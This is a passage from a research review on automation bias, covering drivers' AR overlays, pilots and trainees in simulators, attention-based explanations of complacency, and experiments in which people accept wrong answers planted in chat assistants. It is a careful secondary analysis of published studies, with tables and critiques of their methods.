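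Yet even when the ring was wrong, people chose the wrong side only 24% of the time, while Warden's students failed on 87% of trials with a wrong arrow. The tasks differed in how easily people could see the right answer for themselves. A car swerving into the lane is conspicuous, and the ring vanished almost at once. In the headset experiment, the arrow stayed until the student chose, and the right response was to report that something was missing. Warden's students also had good reason to follow the arrow, since it was right five times in six. Wolfe and colleagues may also have slightly understated the effect, because they replaced four participants who scored below 50% in at least one condition. That rule would exclude anyone who usually followed the wrong ring.

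Other studies add little on wrong overlays. Wolfe and colleagues mention an experiment in which Muela and colleagues stopped road videos and asked viewers what would happen next. Viewers did better when a cue had marked the developing hazard than when it had marked something else, but they answered without time pressure. Wolfe and colleagues also describe two driving-simulator studies in which a box marked hazards. The box did not affect how younger drivers handled the simulator, but it somewhat improved hazard avoidance among older drivers. Neither study included a wrongly placed box. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tests unreliable warnings, but they are sounds, not overlays.

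### Lane overlays that were always right

Several driving-simulator experiments have shown people overlays at the moment an automated car hands back control. The driver has been doing something else and has a few seconds to understand the traffic, so advice about which lane is free could help. Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann (2014) used a green "carpet" on the road to show a safe path and a red one to show a path to avoid. Eriksson, Stanton and colleagues (2019) reported in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers made more correct decisions with the carpets than without them, but did not start to react any sooner.

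Eriksson and colleagues then compared four displays. Their 25 participants played Angry Birds on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. When the car came within 12 seconds of hitting a slow vehicle, the seat vibrated as a signal to take over. Meanwhile, a group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. The driver could pull out ahead of them if they were far enough back, but otherwise had to brake and let them pass.

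In the first condition, drivers had only the vibration. In the second, a blue sphere also highlighted the slow vehicle. In the third, a green carpet covered the left lane when it was free, or a red barrier ran along the lane markings when it was not. In the fourth, a green arrow meant the driver should change lane, and a red arrow meant she should brake. Each driver took over six times with each display.

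| Display | Waited for the cars when the lane was blocked | Pulled out ahead when the lane was free | Braked although the lane was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77.3% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Sphere on the slow vehicle | 78.7% | 86.7% | 33.3% |
| Carpet or barrier | 85.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Arrow | 84.0% | 100% | 6.7% |

The carpet and arrow improved decisions, but the sphere made some decisions worse. Drivers may have taken the sphere for a danger signal, since it showed them where to look but not what to do. In the headset experiment, too, a graphic's usefulness depended on the information it gave people, so adding one to the scene did not guarantee a benefit.

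The drivers did not always follow the overlays. About one time in six, they pulled out in front of the approaching cars despite a red arrow or barrier, and the display was right in all of these cases. They always changed lane when the overlay was green, but they nearly always did so without an overlay too.

Eriksson and colleagues used head movements to look for signs that drivers had stopped checking. In the braking situation, drivers with no overlay had their heads turned further from the road ahead than drivers with the arrow. The difference appeared about 70 metres, or a little more than two seconds, after the request to take over. Drivers with the arrow may have been checking the left lane less, or may have been looking at the arrow, which was in the middle of the lane in front of them. Head angle can't distinguish between these explanations, and drivers can check a mirror by moving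 only their eyes. The researchers ran a separate statistical test at each moment of the drive and describe the results as only indicative.

Even if the drivers did check less, they were not necessarily complacent, because there were no errors to catch. The researchers had also told them that the automation would work perfectly except when it asked them to take over. Because the overlays were never wrong, the researchers could measure how often drivers followed correct advice, but not how often they would make commission errors by following wrong advice. Eriksson and colleagues recommend further research on these errors.

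A correct overlay can still slow drivers' reactions. Lindemann, Muller and Rigoll (2019), in *Exploring the use of augmented reality interfaces for driver assistance*, compared an overlay with a conventional display below the windscreen in short-notice takeovers. With the overlay, drivers steered better and found the task less demanding when they had to steer immediately, but reacted more slowly when they only had to brake or accelerate quickly.

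### Missing warnings

An overlay that marks hazards can also fail by leaving one unmarked. *Differences in drivers' dependence on AR warning information in urban driving environments* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people come to wait for the warning. Participants sat in a simulator, but instead of driving, they watched driving videos and reported pedestrians who ran into the road. One group never saw warnings. Another first watched videos in which a red triangle marked every such pedestrian, then videos in which one of three pedestrians had no triangle.

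Novice drivers in the second group took longer than novices who had never had warnings to notice the unmarked pedestrian by day, but not at night. Experienced drivers were no slower by day and were faster at night. The researchers concluded that novices relax when driving seems easy and begin to depend on the display. This is a form of reliance on the absence of a warning.

The experienced drivers' faster times at night suggest a problem with the comparison. People in the second group had already watched several videos in which pedestrians ran out, so they had more reason to expect another. That expectation would have made them quicker and could have hidden some dependence on the warnings. The groups were also small. The first contained 13 novices, and the paper gives the total for the second as both 36 and 32. The daytime result for novices is plausible, but it needs repeating with people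 who are driving and have seen the same number of pedestrians run out.

### Looking at a brake light and missing it

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard tested attentional tunnelling on a closed road in Virginia. Their 24 participants followed another car at 35 mph while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. They also had to call out when they saw the lead car's brake light, a child-sized mannequin or a small wooden target at the roadside. The messages were unrelated to driving and were not anchored to anything in the scene.

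Drivers missed or responded late to 60 of 576 events. The rate was about 3% when they had no message to read, 10% with one-line messages and 15% with three-line messages. In 33 of the 55 missed or late events with eye-tracking data, the driver had looked at the object for at least a tenth of a second but never reported it. In 29 of those 33, the object was the brake light directly ahead. Keeping drivers' eyes towards the road therefore does not ensure that they notice what is on it.

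The brake light was also harder to notice than the other objects. It came on for only about two seconds, on a car that was supposed to be 150 metres ahead, whereas the roadside objects stayed in place until the driver passed them. No driver completely missed the child. The experiment shows that reading while driving makes people miss things, but it didn't test whether reading from the windscreen is worse than reading the same messages from a dashboard or phone. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard suspect that drivers missed things partly because the messages were separate from the driving task, and they cite two studies in which boxes drawn around hazards made drivers less likely to overlook them.

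### What a direct test would need

To find out whether overlays make drivers follow wrong guidance more, researchers could direct three groups of drivers into a street that a visible sign forbids them to enter. One group would hear the direction, one would see an arrow fixed on the windscreen, and one would see an arrow that appears to lie on the street itself. Simulators for such work are common. Of the 117 studies that Vezzani and colleagues reviewed, 65 were tested only in virtual reality and eight only on the road.

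The number of drivers is a bigger obstacle. Each can be misled only once or twice before she becomes suspicious, so the researchers can't make up for a small sample by repeating the trial. An overlay also has limited room to increase the share of drivers who make the wrong turn, since about four in five of Kennedy's participants turned left on a spoken direction alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 80% to 90% at the usual level of statistical significance, the researchers would need about 200 drivers in each group. Eriksson and colleagues had 25 in total, and de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard had 24.

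## Why do people stop checking a machine's advice?

Kennedy's drivers and Skitka's students could both have checked the machine's advice with a glance. In their influential paper *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that such errors happen because people's attention moves away from whatever the machine is already doing for them. Older explanations concern effort, authority and shared responsibility.

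### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports three explanations Skitka offered for her flight-simulation results. Checking takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can. People also tend to obey authorities, and may treat a computer as one because they think it is smarter than they are. Finally, people work less hard in a group than alone, so someone who treats the machine as a teammate may leave part of the job to it.

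Skitka's own data fit the first two explanations less well than one might expect. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as students without it, and said they tried just as hard. Steering took most of their attention, but they were no better at it, so they do not seem to have put any effort the aid saved them into steering. They also underestimated how often the aid's directives were right, putting the figure at 82% on average when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

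Skitka tested whether people defer to computers by asking 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. The students mostly went with the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference for the computer. Another 69 students made similar choices about a car whose computer and gauges gave conflicting information about the oil pressure, and they showed no overall preference either. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong directives mostly because they fail to look at the other evidence, rather than because they look at it and give it too little weight.

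The averages don't show that the students in the aeroplane version fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Deference may therefore still explain what some people do. People also made these choices on paper, with both readings in front of them and time to think, so the results can't show what happens when someone has to go and look for a reading.

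Some evidence supports the shared responsibility explanation, but it is only correlational. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). They answered after the flight, so some may have been making excuses. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and having a partner made no significant difference to omission or commission errors. Sharing the work may have made the pairs careless and cancelled out the benefit of having a second person to check.

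### How attention moves away from the machine

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people can stop checking a machine without being lazy or overawed by it. Suppose someone has several things to do at once, and a machine is already doing one of them. Checking the machine takes attention from her other tasks, so she gives the machine's task somewhat less attention. How much less depends on her attitude to machines in general, how reliable and consistent this one has been, and how busy she is. She then looks at fewer of the sources that could contradict the machine, or glances at them without taking them in.

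When people skip a check, usually nothing goes wrong, because the machine is usually right. They have saved time without visible harm, so they have a reason to check a little less next time. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop and compare it to what other researchers call "learned carelessness". An opposing loop starts when people notice that the machine has failed, which lowers their trust and leads them to check more. But people who have stopped checking may not notice the failure.

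Inattention can explain both omission and commission errors. It can also explain why people follow a machine they don't especially trust, as Skitka's students did. The students may have doubted the aid in general but had no attention to spare for checking a particular directive.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves, while an automated routine dealt with system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

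People whose automated routine had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied. The attention account predicts this, because people with only one task have nothing else to attend to. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so consistency seems to make people look away even when the machine is not very good.

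In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a much rarer failure that happened only once in a session. People who had other tasks often missed it, more often late in the session than early.

These experiments measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked. If each malfunction shows on a gauge for ten seconds, someone who glances at the gauge every 30 seconds will catch a third of them, while someone who glances every 12 seconds will catch five in six. The first person is complacent only if the machine failed often enough to justify taking more time from her other tasks to check it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. Later experimenters addressed it by working out which items a person needed to check and recording whether she checked them.

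### Pilots who shut down an engine

Pilots may follow wrong advice even though they learn to cross-check their instruments. In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani put crews in a flight simulator and had them decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the engines and recommended shutting down the wrong one. Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews with the electronic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one. The electronic checklist therefore probably did not cause all of the errors.

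Six years later, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described an experiment with airline pilots in a flight simulator. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five indicators, besides the aircraft's alerting system, that could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported a fire, and virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine (the figure usually cited is 100%). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

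This apparent hypocrisy may have another explanation. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that were not there. A pilot who believes she saw a second sign of fire does not think she acted on the message alone.

Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Feeling accountable may therefore be a sign that a pilot is careful rather than the reason.

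### Three routes to the same error

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways a person can come to follow wrong advice. She may not look at the evidence against it, she may look and see the contradiction but believe the machine anyway, or she may look without taking in what she sees.

Researchers trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, the student had to work out which of nine faults it was and order the right repair. Fourteen students did this unaided. The other 42 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis and, in some versions, also listed the necessary actions or carried them out. These students could verify most diagnoses by clicking open two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses before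 ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified the same fault correctly. The aided students had accepted almost all of the correct diagnoses, so their acceptance rate was about 57 percentage points higher for correct diagnoses than for the wrong one. That difference was roughly twice as large as for Skitka's students.

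Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. While the aid was working properly, the aided students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings. The readings they dropped over time were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no more time than they had when the aid was right.

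Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what such people had seen. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

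Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal. It was much lower than normal, but would have been normal if the aid had been right. Like the pilots, they seem to have remembered what the machine had led them to expect.

A memory test can't fully distinguish looking without seeing from discounting. A student might have noticed the low reading, dismissed it and then misremembered it as normal. The timings from the first experiment count against this, because someone who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it. "Looking" in these experiments also means clicking a reading open, which a student could have done out of habit while attending to something else. Still, only one of the 11 clearly discounted the evidence, and discounting was probably rare among Kennedy's drivers too.

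Effort plays a part. Students made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a fault needed only two readings, but 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out the repairs itself skipped the most steps on these complex faults.

The second experiment also tested the two feedback loops. Half the students had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. With so few errors, the difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049 on an exact test), but it fits the checking data. In the groups that worked with the aid for four half-hour blocks, students who had seen it fail later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for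 the others. They kept this up even as their trust recovered, which took about 20 correct diagnoses.

There is less evidence that people check less the longer a machine keeps being right. Students who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had received five, and their checking of the necessary readings did not decline significantly over the session. The two-hour session may have been too short for a decline to appear. Drivers who use the same device for years have far longer to become careless, but these experiments do not show that they do.

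### False alarms and missed hazards

A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Meyer's distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on silence suggests that these failures should change behaviour in different ways. Repeated false alarms should make a driver slower to brake when her collision warning sounds, without giving her reason to doubt its silence. If the system fails to warn her of a stopped lorry, that should make her watch the road more closely, but she has no reason to ignore the next alarm.

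Dixon and Wickens (2006) found roughly this pattern when people flew a simulated drone with an imperfect alerting system. False alarms mainly made people respond less well to alerts. Misses mainly made them spend more time watching the raw data, and they did worse on their other tasks. Bliss and Acton (2003) studied compliance in a driving simulator and found that people reacted better to collision alarms when more of the alarms were true.

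Misses and false alarms do not always have separate effects. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that misses reduced only reliance on silence, whereas false alarms reduced both reliance on silence and compliance. One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice. A driver will almost certainly notice an alarm on an empty road, but she may never learn of a missed hazard that caused no harm. Yet Rice and McCarley (2011) found that false alarms did more damage even when they were no easier to notice than misses. Other researchers have argued that misses can damage trust more when people can easily see what the machine missed, or when a miss could be disastrous.

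*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of error in a simulated automated car. Thirty participants played a word game while the car drove itself through fog. As it approached a junction, the car reported whether it had detected an obstacle and advised either braking or driving on. The participant then had seven seconds to choose. The advice was right on 100%, 75% or 50% of drives, depending on the group.

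Participants followed the advice on 77% of drives where the possible error was a false alarm and 75% of drives where it was a miss, which is not a significant difference. But the experiment was poorly suited to testing Meyer's distinction. The car gave advice on every drive, so participants could never rely on the absence of a warning. Before each new drive, the researchers told them that the system was now a different one from a different supplier, so an earlier false alarm gave them little reason to distrust it. And the "false alarm" drives were all the drives without a pedestrian, including those on which the advice was right.

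Participants reported slightly more trust on those drives than on drives with a pedestrian (3.57 versus 3.46 on a five-point scale). Li and colleagues suggest this was because a miss could mean hitting someone, whereas a false alarm meant only a needless stop. They report the same test statistic for this difference as for another that they call non-significant, so at least one result contains a mistake.

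Participants were rarely misled, and made the right choice on 98% of drives. The rates of compliance and success in the two groups that received wrong advice imply that those groups followed about 98% of the correct advice and only about 7% of the wrong advice. The attention account can explain why they did so well, because the word game stopped when the advice appeared, the junction was in plain view, and the advice was wrong often enough to be worth checking. In the group whose car always gave correct advice, one participant said that by the last few drives she had virtually stopped watching her surroundings.

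### Five predictions for any advice system

These explanations don't depend on the advice being about engines or junctions. So if the attention account and the research on alarms are broadly right, the following should be true of any system that gives advice, including a chat assistant.

1. Most people will follow some wrong advice even when they have evidence against it at hand. In Skitka's simulation, 38 of 39 students followed at least one of the six wrong directives, and nine followed all six. This does not mean that most people will follow any particular piece of wrong advice. Fewer than half of the engineering students did so, and hardly any of the people in the foggy car. The prediction would fail if busy people who received wrong advice repeatedly rejected nearly all of it.

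2. More compelling presentation will raise adherence to right and wrong advice alike. Warden's headset arrow and the electronic engine checklist both point this way, and displays that tell pilots what to do seem to mislead them more than displays that only describe the situation. However, the engineering students were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the aid also recommended repairs or carried them out. With 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

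3. Competing tasks and time pressure will cut checking. The evidence on competing tasks is good, since people in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the failures when they had only one thing to do. The evidence on time pressure is weaker, because none of the experiments above varied it on its own. The argument is that a deadline, like a second task, leaves less attention for checking.

4. Steady high reliability will hide rare errors, and a warning that the system is fallible will help little. Skitka's students and the engineering students all received such a warning. In a later experiment, Skitka told some students that they must verify every directive, which made no significant difference. Teaching them about omission and commission errors worked better, and cut the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Even then, they followed more than 40% of them.

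5. False alarms that people notice will lower their adherence, including to advice that is correct. This may be a reasonable response if most of the alarms are false. But people have to find out that the advice was wrong. A driver who brakes for nothing knows at once, whereas someone who never discovers the mistake has no reason to treat the next piece of advice any differently.

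## Do users of chat assistants follow wrong answers in the same way?

People who consult a chat assistant follow many of its wrong answers, often at nearly the same rate as its right ones. In that respect they resemble the students and pilots in the flight simulators. But the research on attention and alarms led to five predictions about any source of advice, and the experiments on chat assistants support some of them better than others. Researchers plant wrong answers in these experiments, so they know which advice people should have rejected.

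### An assistant that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people first think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

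Each participant answered seven such questions. A chat assistant running on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants then typed their own answer.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory. The 121 without an assistant got 45.8% right. The others got 71.0% right when the assistant was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The 71.0% average includes questions on which people never opened the chat, so the gain from consulting a correct assistant must have been larger than the 25 points reported in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). People with the assistant were more confident (77%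 against 65%), and getting more wrong answers from it did not significantly lower their confidence.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. Including a small online repeat of the first experiment, the full analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

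| Condition in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

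### What the acceptance figures count

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted 93% of the assistant's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Both figures come from the laboratory experiment alone, and they count only questions on which the participant opened the chat. People did that slightly more than half the time. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about

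0.528 × 0.798 = 42%

of the questions for which the assistant had one ready.

Across all their experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people followed the chat's wrong answers 73.2% of the time on questions where they opened it. This average is lower than the earlier figure partly because it includes people who received payment and feedback, who accepted far fewer wrong answers. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected the wrong answer and got the question right, and in the other 7.1% they rejected it but still got the question wrong.

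None of these percentages shows how many mistakes the assistant caused, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Participants without an assistant got 54% of the questions wrong. The assistant's errors lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the questions, or about 27 points on the half where people opened the chat. If the people who opened it would have done about as well alone as anyone else, roughly a third of the wrong answers they accepted were mistakes they would have avoided without it. They would probably have made the other mistakes anyway. The result for the electronic engine checklist is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since some crews with a paper checklist also shut down an engine.

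Participants could have caught many of these errors. For example, it takes a few seconds to check that a ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1.10 come to $1.20. But most people who worked alone also failed at this kind of check, so not every accepted error should be called overreliance.

In the timed experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the assistant once or never, and their accuracy barely depended on whether it was right. The drivers in Kennedy's study could not avoid the voice in this way.

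### Giving up a correct answer

Starting with something people already know is a better way to separate the assistant's influence from their own mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

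The assistant ran on GPT-4.5 and was told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, true or false. In one experiment, with 420 students, the last question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Based on their stated confidence, only about 3% of students would have been expected to switch by chance.

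Many more users of chat assistants followed wrong answers. Among students who had talked to the assistant and never learned whether its earlier answers were right, 38% gave up their correct answer when the assistant had been right about the previous four questions. When it had been wrong about all four, 48% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. These students could have caught the error without an outside source, because they had known the answer a few minutes earlier. However, this assistant had instructions to defend a false answer no matter what, which everyday assistants normally do not.

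People are easier to mislead when they know little. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose an AI model that almost always got these details wrong, though newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Participants could always decline to answer.

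In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a later one, people with access to the AI answered 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without it, yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100 rather than 30. The AI made people worse at the quiz, but most of these errors were not overreliance in the narrow sense, because participants had no way to check a uniform's colour. Someone who wins ten cents for a right answer and loses ten for a wrong one should answer whenever she thinks the AI is right more than half the time. The participants wrongly believed this AI was that accurate, but they had little evidence that it wasn't.

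### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Doctors know much more about medicine than most people know about film costumes, and they can look things up. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

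Half the physicians received its unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The unaltered group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning quality, and the group given errors scored 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group given errors.

The trial's abstract does not give the share of wrong recommendations that physicians followed, but the scores set rough limits on it. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the misled group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), or about 54% using the trial's statistically adjusted difference. The errors did harm, but the physicians still seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the airline pilots, virtually all of whom shut down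 an engine after a false fire message. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case and could consult other sources, whereas the pilots had to deal with an apparent emergency while flying.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone, or whether correct recommendations helped the others.

Together, these experiments support the prediction that most people will follow some wrong advice even when they could have caught the error. The support is strongest for people who choose to consult the assistant. Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence that the assistant can cause mistakes rather than only confirm them.

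### Does a fuller answer mislead more?

The second prediction was that a more compelling presentation would increase adherence to both right and wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues tested this with their used-car prices. Besides the two groups described earlier, one group saw separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications without explanations, and another saw the overall verdict with an explanation.

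| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

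Discrimination was 1.2 points higher with the richest presentation than with the plainest. Each group judged only about 240 cars for which the AI was wrong, so this difference has a margin of error of at least ten points. The true effect could therefore be a moderate improvement or a moderate decline. The evidence is clearer that people followed more of the advice with the richest presentation.

Showing the separate verdicts had this effect only when they agreed, raising adherence to correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and to wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. The verdicts also came from the same AI model, which could make the same mistake about the photographs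 and the specifications. Similarly, a driver gains no extra evidence when her navigation system's voice agrees with its arrow, because both come from the same route calculation.

Jones and colleagues found a larger effect of presentation. Some of their students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, where the assistant was always wrong, 42% of students who had a conversation gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw a hint. A conversation can evidently mislead people much more often than a bare recommendation. The 17% is close to the rate in Berger and colleagues' datasets, where people accepted 20% of the advice that wrongly contradicted them.

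But conversation can also help people recognise a correct answer. On the first four questions, students who received no feedback switched to the assistant's answer in 81% of conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the rates were 25% and 32%. Conversation raised adherence to wrong answers by 16 percentage points and to correct answers by 56, which contradicts the prediction that both would rise alike. The difference is large, but it needs repeating because the researchers had not planned this comparison and each student used an assistant that was either always right or always wrong on these questions.

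The two experiments gave people different kinds of extra information. In a conversation about a physics problem, a student can test the assistant's argument against what she knows, and Jones and colleagues note that the assistant had trouble defending some wrong answers coherently. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car.

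People also need some knowledge to judge an argument. When Jones and colleagues chose questions on which students had very little confidence, the students were no more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that participants who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of correct ones, a discrimination of minus 11 points. They attribute this to their deliberate use of questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study, and do not expect it to apply generally. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises their other findings that explanations can make people rely more on an assistant, while sources can help them reject wrong answers.

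In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants received advice from an AI model while predicting people's incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

On this evidence, a fuller answer usually makes people more likely to accept errors, but it can also help them tell good advice from bad if it contains something they can check.

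### Time pressure

The attention account predicts that people in a hurry will check less. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). Under the limit, people followed correct answers less often and opened the chat slightly less often.

That looks like evidence against the prediction, but Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if the participant ran out of time. Someone who opened the chat, read the correct answer and failed to type it in time may therefore have counted as not following it.

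In their pooled analysis, people under time pressure rejected the assistant's wrong answer and got the question right in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. They rejected it but still failed in 13.8%, and followed it in the remaining 80%, compared with the 72.3% reported for the experiment. A difference in how unfinished answers were counted could explain the gap. On either figure, time pressure reduced successful corrections more than it increased acceptance of wrong answers.

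*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that 28 people who assessed pathology images with AI advice relied on it slightly more under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's suggestion) to 1 (adopting it fully), they averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. These averages combine good and bad advice, and the AI was not a chat assistant.

Participants in these experiments did not have a second task to do at the same time. This is a serious gap because the strongest evidence from flight simulators concerned competing tasks. We therefore can't tell whether people check an assistant's answers less when they are also doing something else, such as answering emails.

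### A good record

When advice is consistently right, people should be more likely to miss an occasional error, because they stop expecting one. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support this, but only when people find out that the earlier advice was right. Students talked to an assistant that answered four questions correctly and then got the last one wrong. Of those who saw the correct answer after each question, 67% accepted the wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. The groups had between 39 and 61 students, so a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

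Drivers usually receive this kind of feedback without asking for it. Someone who follows a correct direction soon finds herself on the right road, as Kennedy's participants did five times before they reached the forbidden turn. A person who asks a chat assistant about physics may never learn whether the answer was right.

For the same reason, an unreliable assistant can go undetected. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave 128 students no feedback, then ended with a question the students were unsure about. The assistant persuaded 90% of those for whom it had always been right, 88% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 89% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The Seattle drivers with bad traffic information discovered its errors when they ended up in a jam, but these students had nothing similar to alert them.

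People were also quick to trust the AI. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave participants either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, people accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. They did not know for certain which they had, though nearly everyone who talked to the AI guessed correctly. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded people 90% of the time, a small increase because the rate was already high.

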